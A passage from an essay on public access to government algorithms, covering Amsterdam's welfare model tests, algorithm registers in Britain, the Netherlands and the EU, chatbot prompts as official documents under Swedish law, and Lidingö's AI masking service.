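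A Swedish authority can black out the names in a register and release the rest, but nobody knows how to redact one person's information from a language model's weights, so a requester would probably get all the weights or none. Agencies should not be able to use this as a reason to withhold small models.

### Testing without the file

If a model file is too dangerous to release, or readers couldn't understand it, an agency can keep the file and let outsiders test the model, as Amsterdam did. In January 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked the city for records of a model that Amsterdam was developing to pick welfare applications for investigation. The city complied at once, which surprised the reporters.

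According to Lighthouse Reports' account of the Amsterdam project, the model had 15 inputs and a cutoff of 0.56. The city had chosen an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that people can interpret, which falls somewhere between the housing model and Rotterdam's trees. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing data on individual applicants, so the reporters designed the tests and the city ran them on its own computers. The city returned only the number of people in each group whom the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. The tables covered eight ways of dividing up the applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after the city tried to correct its bias.

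These totals showed the reporters biases that they could not have found by reading the weights, even though anyone could interpret the model and its builders were trying to be fair. The first version flagged 53 per cent of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 35 per cent of those with it. The city adjusted the training data, which removed most of the difference in wrong flags. But when it tried the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. The city gave up the project that November.

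The case for test access is strong because it gave the reporters the outcomes they had lacked in Rotterdam, and no applicant's data left the city. Existing evaluations have a similar advantage and are easier to request in Sweden because they are already documents, whereas chapter 2 gives nobody a clear right to have an agency run a test.

The objection is that the authority then controls what outsiders see. The newsroom acknowledged that the city could have supplied wrong or even invented figures, although it saw no sign of this. More worryingly, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and the differences were too large to be rounding errors. Outsiders can partly guard against false figures by checking that the totals in different tables agree, since men and women together are the same applicants as citizens and non-citizens together. Inventing eight consistent tables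 takes some effort. An agency can also publish an artificial population like Rotterdam's, with the model's score for each invented person, so that outsiders can compare these scores with the logs.

No such check helps if the agency refuses access. Amsterdam opened its model because it had built it carefully and had little to be ashamed of, whereas the Swedish agency would not even release the results of its own fairness procedure. If access depends on an agency's goodwill, outsiders will mostly be able to test only the systems that least need outside testing.

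An agency may also never have run the evaluation that matters. The evaluations Rotterdam released gave the model's overall accuracy but no figures for separate groups. The model's source code contained a script for testing whether it picked too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for the city's data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

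## Duties to publish without a request, 2016–2026

People can use an access request only if they know or suspect that there is something to ask for. Rejected applicants alerted Civio to the errors in Spain's BOSCO program, and the parent who challenged Gothenburg's school placements had a son among the misplaced children. People flagged by a risk model have fewer clues because they may never find out they were flagged, as in Rotterdam.

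Kaun and Taranu (2020) report in *Automating Society Report 2020* that they asked 321 Swedish government agencies in November 2019 whether they made automated decisions, and in which areas. By the end of the month, 213 had replied and 84 had not, and the researchers could not reach the other 24. Only 15 agencies reported automated decisions, mostly through robotic process automation, which is software that works through forms on a screen much as an official would.

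The question caused some of the trouble. According to *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020), it covered "all automated decisions with direct effects for a person", and several agencies wrote back to ask what that meant. Some counted only robotic process automation, while others included the algorithms of the social media they used to reach the public. The researchers had also asked a question instead of requesting a document, and an agency that had never listed its automated processes had no list to send.

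The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports that the 13 agencies that answered its survey made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of these (82 per cent) without any official taking part, or about a dozen for every inhabitant. The 13 agencies ran 112 automated processes. Automated decisions had existed in Sweden since the 1970s.

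The two surveys agree fairly well on how many agencies automate decisions, so the researchers may not have missed many large users. But the figure of 15 agencies does not convey the volume of 121 million decisions, and both surveys left out important systems. Neither covered the municipalities, such as Trelleborg and Gothenburg. The auditors also reported that no agency made decisions with AI, although the Social Insurance Agency, one of three they examined closely, was already scoring parents with its risk model. The model was presumably not counted because it did not make the final decision.

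A public list would spare requesters the kind of guesswork that a government office demanded of the copyist Dalman in 1834.

### France's duty to publish the rules

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 created two duties for authorities that base decisions about individuals on algorithms. They must give an affected person, on request, the rules of the algorithm and the main features of how they applied it. They must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online without a request. Both duties exempt legally protected secrets. Both apply even if the algorithm is only part of the basis for the decision, so an authority can't avoid them by involving a human official, as it may be able to under Article 22 of the GDPR.

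In 2018 Parliament made an exception for university admissions. Applicants to French universities use a national platform, Parcoursup, but each programme's admissions panel examines its own applications, sometimes with software. The new law treated both duties as met once applicants knew they could ask for the criteria applied to them and the reasons for the decision. The student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for the algorithms it used on applications and their source code, and got no reply. After a local court rejected its claim, the union went to the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, which sent the constitutional question to the Constitutional Council.

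In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, the Constitutional Council held that Article 15 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 guarantees a right of access to administrative documents. The article does not mention documents, but it allows society to "ask a public official for an accounting of his administration". Under the decision, parliament may limit access only for constitutional reasons or in the public interest, and no further than the purpose justifies.

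The judges then accepted most of the exception for universities. They reasoned that secrecy protects the independence of the admissions panels and that no algorithm may decide an application alone. Applicants can read the general criteria beforehand, and rejected applicants can ask how the panel weighed those criteria. But the exception would have prevented outsiders from ever learning which criteria a panel had used, and the judges found this disproportionate once the year's admissions were over. Each institution must therefore publish its criteria afterwards and report to what extent it used algorithms.

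Both sides claimed victory. UNEF (2020) told the press that institutions now had to publish the algorithms themselves. In an answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the government maintained that panels could keep their documents confidential, including any algorithmic processing. The government's reading is closer to the text, which allows a university to report truthfully that software ranked applicants by their marks without disclosing that it counted mathematics three times. But its answer was one-sided, because the ruling also gave the public a constitutional right, as the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale (2020) acknowledged in a legal newsletter that July.

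The ministry had already published the national platform's code in 2018. That code assigns places after the panels have ranked their applicants, so it does not show how the panels made their rankings. Outsiders depend on each panel's report for that, and the ruling sets no minimum level of detail for these reports.

### Britain's transparency records

In November 2021 the British government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool, together with a searchable collection of completed records. Progress was slow while the standard was voluntary. OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, mentions only six records from the 2022 pilot projects. In 2025 the standard became mandatory for central government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers.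 The requirement is government policy, not an act of parliament.

Each record has two tiers, a plain-language summary and a detailed account for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* adds that records describe the training data, the underlying technology, how risks are handled and what part staff play. The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* deliberately defines an algorithmic tool broadly and includes tools that an authority has bought.

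The Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025) refers to a separate policy on scope and exemptions, last updated in December 2024. The duty to publish covers tools that significantly influence decisions that affect the public, or that deal with the public directly. The exemptions broadly follow those of the Freedom of Information Act, so a department can leave out roughly the same information it could refuse to release on request.

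By April 2026 the collection held 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Departments had also met a target to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool they had identified by March of that year. But the departments had drawn up the list of tools themselves, and the target excluded their attached public bodies, many of which the standard also binds. Thirteen Swedish agencies counted 112 automated processes in 2019, so 125 records seem few for Britain, which has more than six times Sweden's population. The comparison is rough because Britain may not count simple automated processes as algorithmic tools.

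Mandatory publication does not guarantee useful information. Australia has required government bodies to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative.

### What auditors found in the Dutch register

Dutch ministries are supposed to list their high-risk AI systems, and any other algorithms with a substantial impact on people, in a register that municipalities also use. It held several hundred entries by the end of 2024, far more than the British collection has now. Each ministry reviews its own algorithms and decides which have enough impact to be listed. The prime minister's ministry finished its review in 2024 with a single entry.

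The government's internal audit service has since checked 37 entries from ten central government bodies. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results, which came out in October 2026. The bodies nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but the substantive fields mostly did not follow the official standard. The field for the considerations behind the algorithm listed almost only advantages. Two thirds of the entries left the impact assessment field blank, and outsiders could not understand a third of all the entries.

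Five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. Officials were also unsure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it. Requesters often can't get the weights of a rented model, and if the agency doesn't register the model, the public may not learn that it exists.

Auditors who check only a register's existing entries cannot find algorithms that were never registered. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on an article in *de Volkskrant*, describes one such algorithm. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to pay back a lot of childcare benefit. The agency offers them a personal adviser before the debt grows, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted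 by June 2024. The Netherlands Court of Audit criticised the algorithm in May 2025. Colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents, and the auditors worried that the agency might use the information for supervision or fraud control. In December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it.

### The EU database for high-risk systems

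The EU's AI Act, which is binding in every member state, will create a public database of high-risk AI systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including decisions on public benefits and on admission to education. The company or authority that provides a system for one of these uses must register it, with its purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, and the instructions for use. A public authority that uses the system must also register that use, with summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

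The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus package that deals with AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the section containing the registration duty, but that duty applies only to systems the act classifies as high-risk. The classification rules now start in December 2027, so in effect nobody has to register before then. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026.

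The act applies to a system already in use only if its design is later changed significantly, but public authorities must bring their systems into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. The invented housing agency could therefore run its present risk model for more than three years without registering it. After that, it might still argue that the model only picks files for checking and so does not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

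Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that is closed to the public, and even there the provider does not have to describe the inputs or how the system works. People have particular trouble finding out what an authority knows about them in these areas.

A provider that concludes its Annex III system poses no significant risk must still register it. The original act also required a short summary of the provider's grounds, but the 2026 regulation removed that requirement to reduce costs. National authorities can still ask the provider for its full assessment. If a Swedish authority did so, the assessment would become an official document on arrival, and anyone could request it, subject to the secrecy rules. But a requester would have to know which assessments the authority had asked for.

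The most serious gap for Sweden is that the act does not cover programs without AI that only carry out rules written by people. Trelleborg's welfare program, BOSCO and Gothenburg's placement program would all fall outside it, as would the 121 million decisions that the Swedish auditors counted.

| | Britain | Netherlands | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Departments and arm's-length bodies | Ministries and other public bodies, including municipalities | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems |
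| What they report | A plain summary, then data, technology, risks and the role of staff | Among other things, considerations and impact assessments | Purpose, inputs and logic; summaries of impact assessments |
| What stays out | Roughly what a department could refuse to a requester | Algorithms that the body thinks have little impact | Rule-based software; police and migration systems, from public view |
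| Entries | 125 in April 2026 | Several hundred by the end of 2024 | None required before December 2027 |

Deciding what to count is difficult for all three registers, as it was for the Swedish agencies it confused in 2019. As Vinge and Fjaestad point out, even a laminated flow chart on an office wall is an algorithm. A register needs a narrower definition, and the authority that applies it is usually the one that would have to report.

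### A register entry and an internal memo

Suppose the housing agency registers its risk model. The entry could read: "The model helps our investigators concentrate on applications with a higher risk of error. It considers changes of address and differences in declared income. An investigator always makes the final decision." Every sentence is true, and a tenant can understand the entry.

Suppose a reporter requests the memo in which the agency set the cutoff. The memo records that 10,000 applications arrive each month, that the investigators can handle 1,200, and that the 1,200th highest score was 0.35. The cutoff therefore depends on how many applications the investigators can handle, which readers of the entry would not guess. If illness in the department cut that number to 900, the cutoff might rise to 0.42, and the applicant who scored 0.40 would get her money at once, even though her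 income and her two moves had not changed.

The entry's writer was addressing the public and had a system to defend, while the memo's writer needed to tell colleagues how many files to expect. The Dutch entries that list advantages and no drawbacks suggest that this difference affects entries in practice. The benefits agency could accurately register *Persoonlijk begeleiden* as a way to help parents avoid debt without mentioning who could open the advisers' notes. Rotterdam could truthfully have advertised its test for bias, even though the test was unused.

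Documents made for internal use have their own faults. Trelleborg's files were nearly unreadable and exposed residents' identities, and an entry written for the public should avoid both problems. Internal documents also go out of date. Swedish officials know that a stranger may read them, so a worried official might settle a model's cutoff by telephone rather than in writing. The nobles of 1766 similarly expected delegates to stop speaking freely. People who have never heard of a model could at least learn from an entry that it exists, but they would not know to request a memo about it.

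A register could help requesters more if each entry also listed the documents behind it by title and date, such as the impact assessment, the latest evaluation, the contract and the decision on the cutoff. This would take an agency little work, since it ought to have the documents on file, and it would leave less room for flattering descriptions. Dalman wanted something similar, a list that the office kept for its own work. Until registers include such lists, their gaps can serve as a rough substitute. A Dutch reader who finds the field for impact assessments empty knows to request that document next, and the authority may reply that it has none, which the entry did not state.

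## Prompts and outputs of generative AI as official documents, 2023–2026

Officials now ask chatbots questions they might once have sent a colleague in a memo. Most chatbots save these exchanges, and people in several countries have asked to read them.

In 2025 two broadcasters used Washington State's public records law to obtain the ChatGPT records of two city governments. Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article by the lawyer Steve Zansberg, reports that staff had used the chatbot for mayors' letters, grant applications and replies to citizens. Half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham to state officials, seeking money for a Native American tribe, came word for word from ChatGPT. Some of the exchanges also led to allegations of bid-rigging. The city's finished letters would not have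 revealed the copied text or the exchanges behind the allegations.

The Texas transport department released many of its employees' conversations the same year. In Britain, a journalist obtained the prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* compares them with the WhatsApp messages of Boris Johnson and his advisers, which became public through the COVID-19 inquiry.

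The US housing department and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, refused requests for the prompts and answers behind some of their policies. The housing department cited the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' discussions before a decision. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for withholding its mayor's AI chats from a television station. No American court had published a decision on the question by September 2026.

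Zansberg thinks the public is entitled to know everything that shapes an AI's answer, including the data and the programming. An agency that rents its chatbot usually can't provide those because it has no access to the supplier's model. Prompts and answers are easier to provide, since officials have them on their own screens.

Swedish law has no general ground for keeping officials' deliberations secret. It protects unfinished work by not treating it as an official document until a certain point, so a Swedish dispute over chat records would mostly depend on what kind of document each record is.

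### An investigator asks for a summary

Suppose an investigator is assigned to the housing applicant with the score of 0.40. He uploads her 60-page file to a chatbot that the agency rents from an outside company and types, "Summarise this file and list any sign of undeclared income." The answer includes 5,000 kronor a month from a lodger. Added to the 21,000 kronor she declared, that would put her over the 25,000 limit, and she would lose the allowance. In fact, the lodger paid her at an address she has since left.

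The agency holds whatever the investigator can call up on his screen, normally the uploaded file, the prompt, the answer and his chat history. Fridén and colleagues, the lawyers for Sweden's county administrative boards, note that some suppliers also keep prompts and answers temporarily on their own servers for security checks and support. The agency holds those copies only if it can open them itself, for instance because its administrators can export them.

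Rulings on e-mail give a fair idea of how a court would treat a prompt. Internal documents normally become official when the authority settles the case, but unfiled drafts never do. In a dispute over e-mails at the National Audit Office, the Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) restated that notes officials make only to prepare a case do not become official either, unless they add facts to the case or the authority archives them.

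In *HFD 2024 Not 42* (2024), Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen applied these exceptions to a request for an internal e-mail in which Audit Office staff discussed the handling of a case, with drafts attached. The e-mail added no facts, and nobody had archived it or the drafts, so none of them were official documents.

The investigator's prompt looks much like that e-mail. If he had typed "she told me on the phone that she has a lodger", he would have added a fact, and that part of the prompt would become official once the agency settled her case.

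Fridén and colleagues suggest that a prompt may be a kind of intermediate product and therefore not official, while the answer may count as finished and therefore official. They stress that no court has tested this. The distinction is hard to defend for summaries, because a summary that only repeats the file adds nothing to the case and should be treated like the prompt. Oddly, this gives the faulty summary a better claim to be official than an accurate one, because its error, the lodger's 5,000 kronor, is new to the case.

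The chat history could be partly open from the start. JO, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, has confirmed that an e-mail log is an official document. A list of when each official used the chatbot resembles such a log, so a requester could probably get it while the cases were still pending, after the agency had removed any secret details. Each conversation would need a separate assessment. But she could learn from the list that the investigator had consulted a chatbot the day before he refused the allowance, which the refusal letter might not mention.

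Ulf Kristersson said as Sweden's prime minister that he regularly used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for "another opinion", according to a Guardian report relayed in UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. His spokesperson said that he did not enter sensitive information. The exception for notes applies to those that prepare a case, so it might not cover a request for general advice, and the chatbot's answer could become an official document as soon as it was complete. A journalist requesting the chats would still have to show that the Government Offices held them, even though they might be stored in Kristersson's personal account. If a minister refused the request, no court could review the decision.

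### When text comes back from the supplier

The e-mail rulings concern documents that stayed inside an authority. But the chatbot's supplier is an outside company, and a document normally becomes official as soon as an authority sends it out or receives it from someone else.

The Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) dealt with part of this problem in *HFD 2024 Not 6* (2024). In 2023 a man identified as T.J. asked the Audit Office for a document from an unfinished audit, which a project group was editing together in Microsoft Teams. The office refused, arguing that Microsoft only supplied storage space and that using it was no different from sending a draft to a colleague through a mail server. T.J. wanted the court to declare that the document, as it stood when he requested it, was official.

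The judges rejected his appeal because the office had uploaded the document only for technical processing or storage. The constitution's rules on such processing presuppose that an authority does not make a document official merely by handing it over for that purpose. Otherwise, an agency that moved its drafts to a rented server would open them all to the public.

This should cover the applicant's file when the investigator uploads it, provided that the chatbot counts as technical processing. The answer is more difficult. Teams gave the auditors back the text they had written, whereas a chatbot produces text that nobody at the agency wrote. Much depends on whether that is still only technical processing:

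| Record | If the chatbot only processes the agency's material | If the supplier counts as an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded file | Its status does not change | Drafts and notes in it become official, because the agency has sent them out |
| The prompt | Closed, unless it adds a fact or the agency archives it | Official when the investigator sends it |
| The answer | Closed on the same terms as the prompt | Official on arrival |
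| The list of chats | Probably official from the first entry | Probably official from the first entry |
| The supplier's own logs | Outside the right of access, unless the agency can open them | Outside the right of access, unless the agency can open them |

Summarising probably belongs in the middle column, because Article 9 of *The Freedom of the Press Act* refers to the processing of a document that the authority has provided, and the summary comes from such a document. An open question, such as how courts treat income from lodgers, fits less well. The model answers it from its training or a web search, so the result looks more like a consultant's letter than a processed file.

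Agencies have a second reason to favour the middle column. A provision in the secrecy act lets an authority share secret information with a company that only processes or stores it technically on the authority's behalf, unless this would be inappropriate. The Swedish government points out that technical processing and storage mean the same there as in the constitutional rule. If summarising is more than technical processing, the answers are open to requests from the moment they arrive, and this provision did not allow the investigator to upload the applicant's bank statements. An agency that relies on the provision to defend using an outside chatbot for secret files is therefore also arguing that the chats are not open to requests.

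Fridén and colleagues' general rule is that nobody should enter secret information into an outside AI system. If the county boards build and run a system themselves, the information stays within the authority, but the boards would then have to decide whether their training data and logs are official documents.

An AI answer that counts as an official document may still be secret. The agency would black out most of a summary of the applicant's finances before giving it to a reporter. It would have less to protect in a policy chat, such as a manager's request for arguments for lowering the cutoff, although it could still argue that disclosing the cutoff would help people cheat.

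Deletion may matter more than secrecy. Users can often set a chatbot to erase old conversations automatically, but a state agency may destroy official documents only under rules or decisions from the National Archives. Fridén and colleagues therefore conclude that the county boards would need such rules for chats if these turn out to be official documents. If an agency assumes all its chats are mere notes and a court later disagrees, a requester could win access to chats that have already been deleted.

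### Directive 2026:116

On 3 September 2026 the government appointed an inquiry into these questions through directive 2026:116, giving several reasons. Authorities use AI much more than before, and in December 2025 the government had instructed more than 100 of them to report on how they could increase their capacity to use it. This use may move large amounts of information across an authority's boundary, and AI tools may create new documents. The constitutional rules were written with other technology in mind. Because there are no guiding rulings, the government worries that uncertainty about the rules will slow authorities down at a time when Sweden wants to be among the world's ten leading AI countries.

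The inquiry has four tasks:

1. Describe and analyse how authorities use AI, including AI tools in outside cloud services.
2. Analyse to what extent recordings that such tools and services generate or store are official documents.
3. Analyse how the use of these tools and services affects the public's access to official documents.
4. Assess how this use is likely to develop, especially in relation to public access.

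The second task covers the investigator's prompt and answer, but does not name the source code or weights behind them.

The third task is the only one that puts the requester's interests first. The government finds it particularly interesting that the new technology might make official some documents that were not official before, which can be read as support for wider access or as concern about the burden on agencies. Elsewhere in the directive, it asks whether the law "unnecessarily" hinders the use of AI. The inquiry must consult the Social Insurance Agency, which rejected nearly every request about its own risk model, along with the tax agency, the statistics office and a selection of municipalities and regions. The directive does not mention journalists or anyone else who makes access requests.

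The directive's figures on AI use also predate ChatGPT. In 2019, 23 per cent of public sector units used AI, and in 2021 almost 27 per cent did. The first task therefore addresses a gap in knowledge, which the inquiry could fill by asking authorities for their chatbot logs.

The inquiry must report by 15 November 2027, and the government has not asked it to draft legislation. Any change to the Freedom of the Press Act would need two votes in parliament with a general election between them, and the next ordinary election after that deadline is in 2030. Well before then, courts will probably have to decide whether prompts and answers are official documents.

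### More documents by routine means

The right of access already covers compilations that an authority can make by "routine means", and AI could also add to these. A reporter might ask the housing agency how many of last year's refusals involved income from a lodger. If the agency's software has no field for lodgers, staff would have to read thousands of files, and the agency could decline the request. If the agency has a language model that searches all its files, an official could type the question and get a number within minutes. The agency would then arguably hold the requested compilation.

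Fridén and colleagues think AI will probably widen access in this way and so require authorities to make more extensive secrecy assessments. The law firm Kahn Pedersen went further in a study for the town of Lidingö, concluding that AI services may substantially expand the principle of public access, according to *Rätt till insyn* (Perner, 2026), a presentation by the town's project leader. A number from a language model could be as wrong as the 5,000 kronor figure. An agency might also put off buying a good search tool because of the requests it would then have to meet.

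### Lidingö's masking service

The Parliamentary Ombudsman says Swedish authorities should normally answer a request for a copy on the day they receive it, but may take longer if the material is extensive. The Government Offices once took eight days to handle a request for e-mail logs, citing the time its secrecy review had taken. Uppsala kommun's *Svar på motion om AI för offentliga handlingar från Kent Kumpula (SD)* records that a councillor proposed in May 2025 that the city investigate how AI could speed up the release of documents.

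Lidingö, a municipality of about 49,000 people near Stockholm, found that the secrecy review took more work than any other part of a request for official documents. In 2024 the town and its IT supplier, Atea, worked with Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, on the legal problems of using AI to help release documents. IMY published the results in *Utlämnande av allmänna handlingar med hjälp av AI* (2024).

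Under the original plan, people would ask a chatbot on the town's website for documents. A language model with access to all the town's official documents would find the right ones and suggest what to black out, and an official would check the result before release. IMY concluded that this probably had no legal basis at present. The town would have had to copy its registers into a separate searchable database, and IMY was unsure what compilations people could then demand, particularly of sensitive data. The service might also miss relevant documents, and it was doubtful how much time officials would save if they had to check for that themselves.

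Lidingö settled for a masking service. An official collects the requested documents, and a small language model running locally marks direct personal data such as names. A larger model in Atea's data centre then looks for direct data and also for indirect data, which are details that identify someone in combination, such as a job title and a street. The official decides what to black out and releases the documents. IMY thought there was probably a legal basis for this, as long as the official checks everything independently.

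In Atea's tests, the service found more than 80 per cent of the personal data that the law required the town to hide. If Trelleborg had run its welfare code through such a tool and released the result unchecked, up to 50 of the 250 residents might still have been exposed. Checking helps, but an official who sees 200 correct marks may not look hard for the other 50. IMY compared the risks with those of a tool in which officials mark everything by hand, and saw no sign that the quality of the review would suffer. This was reasonable given the project's results, but the participants had tested the models only on invented data, which may be easier than a real social services file.

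The 80 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much the model masks unnecessarily. A program that blacked out every word would find 100 per cent of the personal data. Perner lists both too much and too little masking as risks. Officials have more reason to fear masking too little, because a leaked name harms someone and causes a scandal, whereas a requester cannot see what lies under an unnecessary black bar. She can ask for a formal decision and appeal, but she has to suspect something first. A town that uses such a service could publish how often its officials remove the marks the model proposes, which would give requesters some idea of how often it masks too much.

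The project ended in November 2025, after receiving nearly 2 million kronor from the state innovation agency, Vinnova. Vinnova's *Right of access*, which contains the participants' own description of the project, reports that they met their objective by developing and testing the masking service, but gives no new accuracy figure. They also built a first version of a document search, reviving part of the original idea. In March 2026 Perner still presented a wholly "automagic" process as the goal.

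### Requests that AI writes

Requesters also use generative AI, and some authorities complain about it. In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, passes on reports from officials that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and wide in scope, and that this may explain why many authorities received more requests in 2025. Some of these requests may cite rulings that do not exist. The ICO nevertheless tells authorities that such requests are generally valid and that they can handle them under existing principles.

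Polish local authorities want the law on access to public information changed. They have written to the prime minister about requests containing hundreds of questions, often prepared by AI and sometimes about critical infrastructure, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Dostęp do informacji publicznej może zagrażać bezpieczeństwu. Pytania tworzy AI* (2026). A Swedish authority could hardly refuse a request because a chatbot had written it, since it normally may not ask who the requester is or why they want the documents.

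An authority may ask how a requester will use documents when the answer affects secrecy, and using AI can then count against her. *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar* (Kindbom, 2026) reports that an administrative court of appeal refused a news agency documents from the Swedish Prosecution Authority. The court did not regard AI-generated articles about criminal cases as journalism, and it referred to the EU Court of Justice's judgment on Lexbase, a Swedish service for looking up people's court cases. A year earlier, in the Siren case, the Supreme Court had let a news agency use names from criminal files in its own news texts. After the new ruling, a reporter who has a chatbot write up trials may get fewer documents than a colleague who writes the same stories herself.
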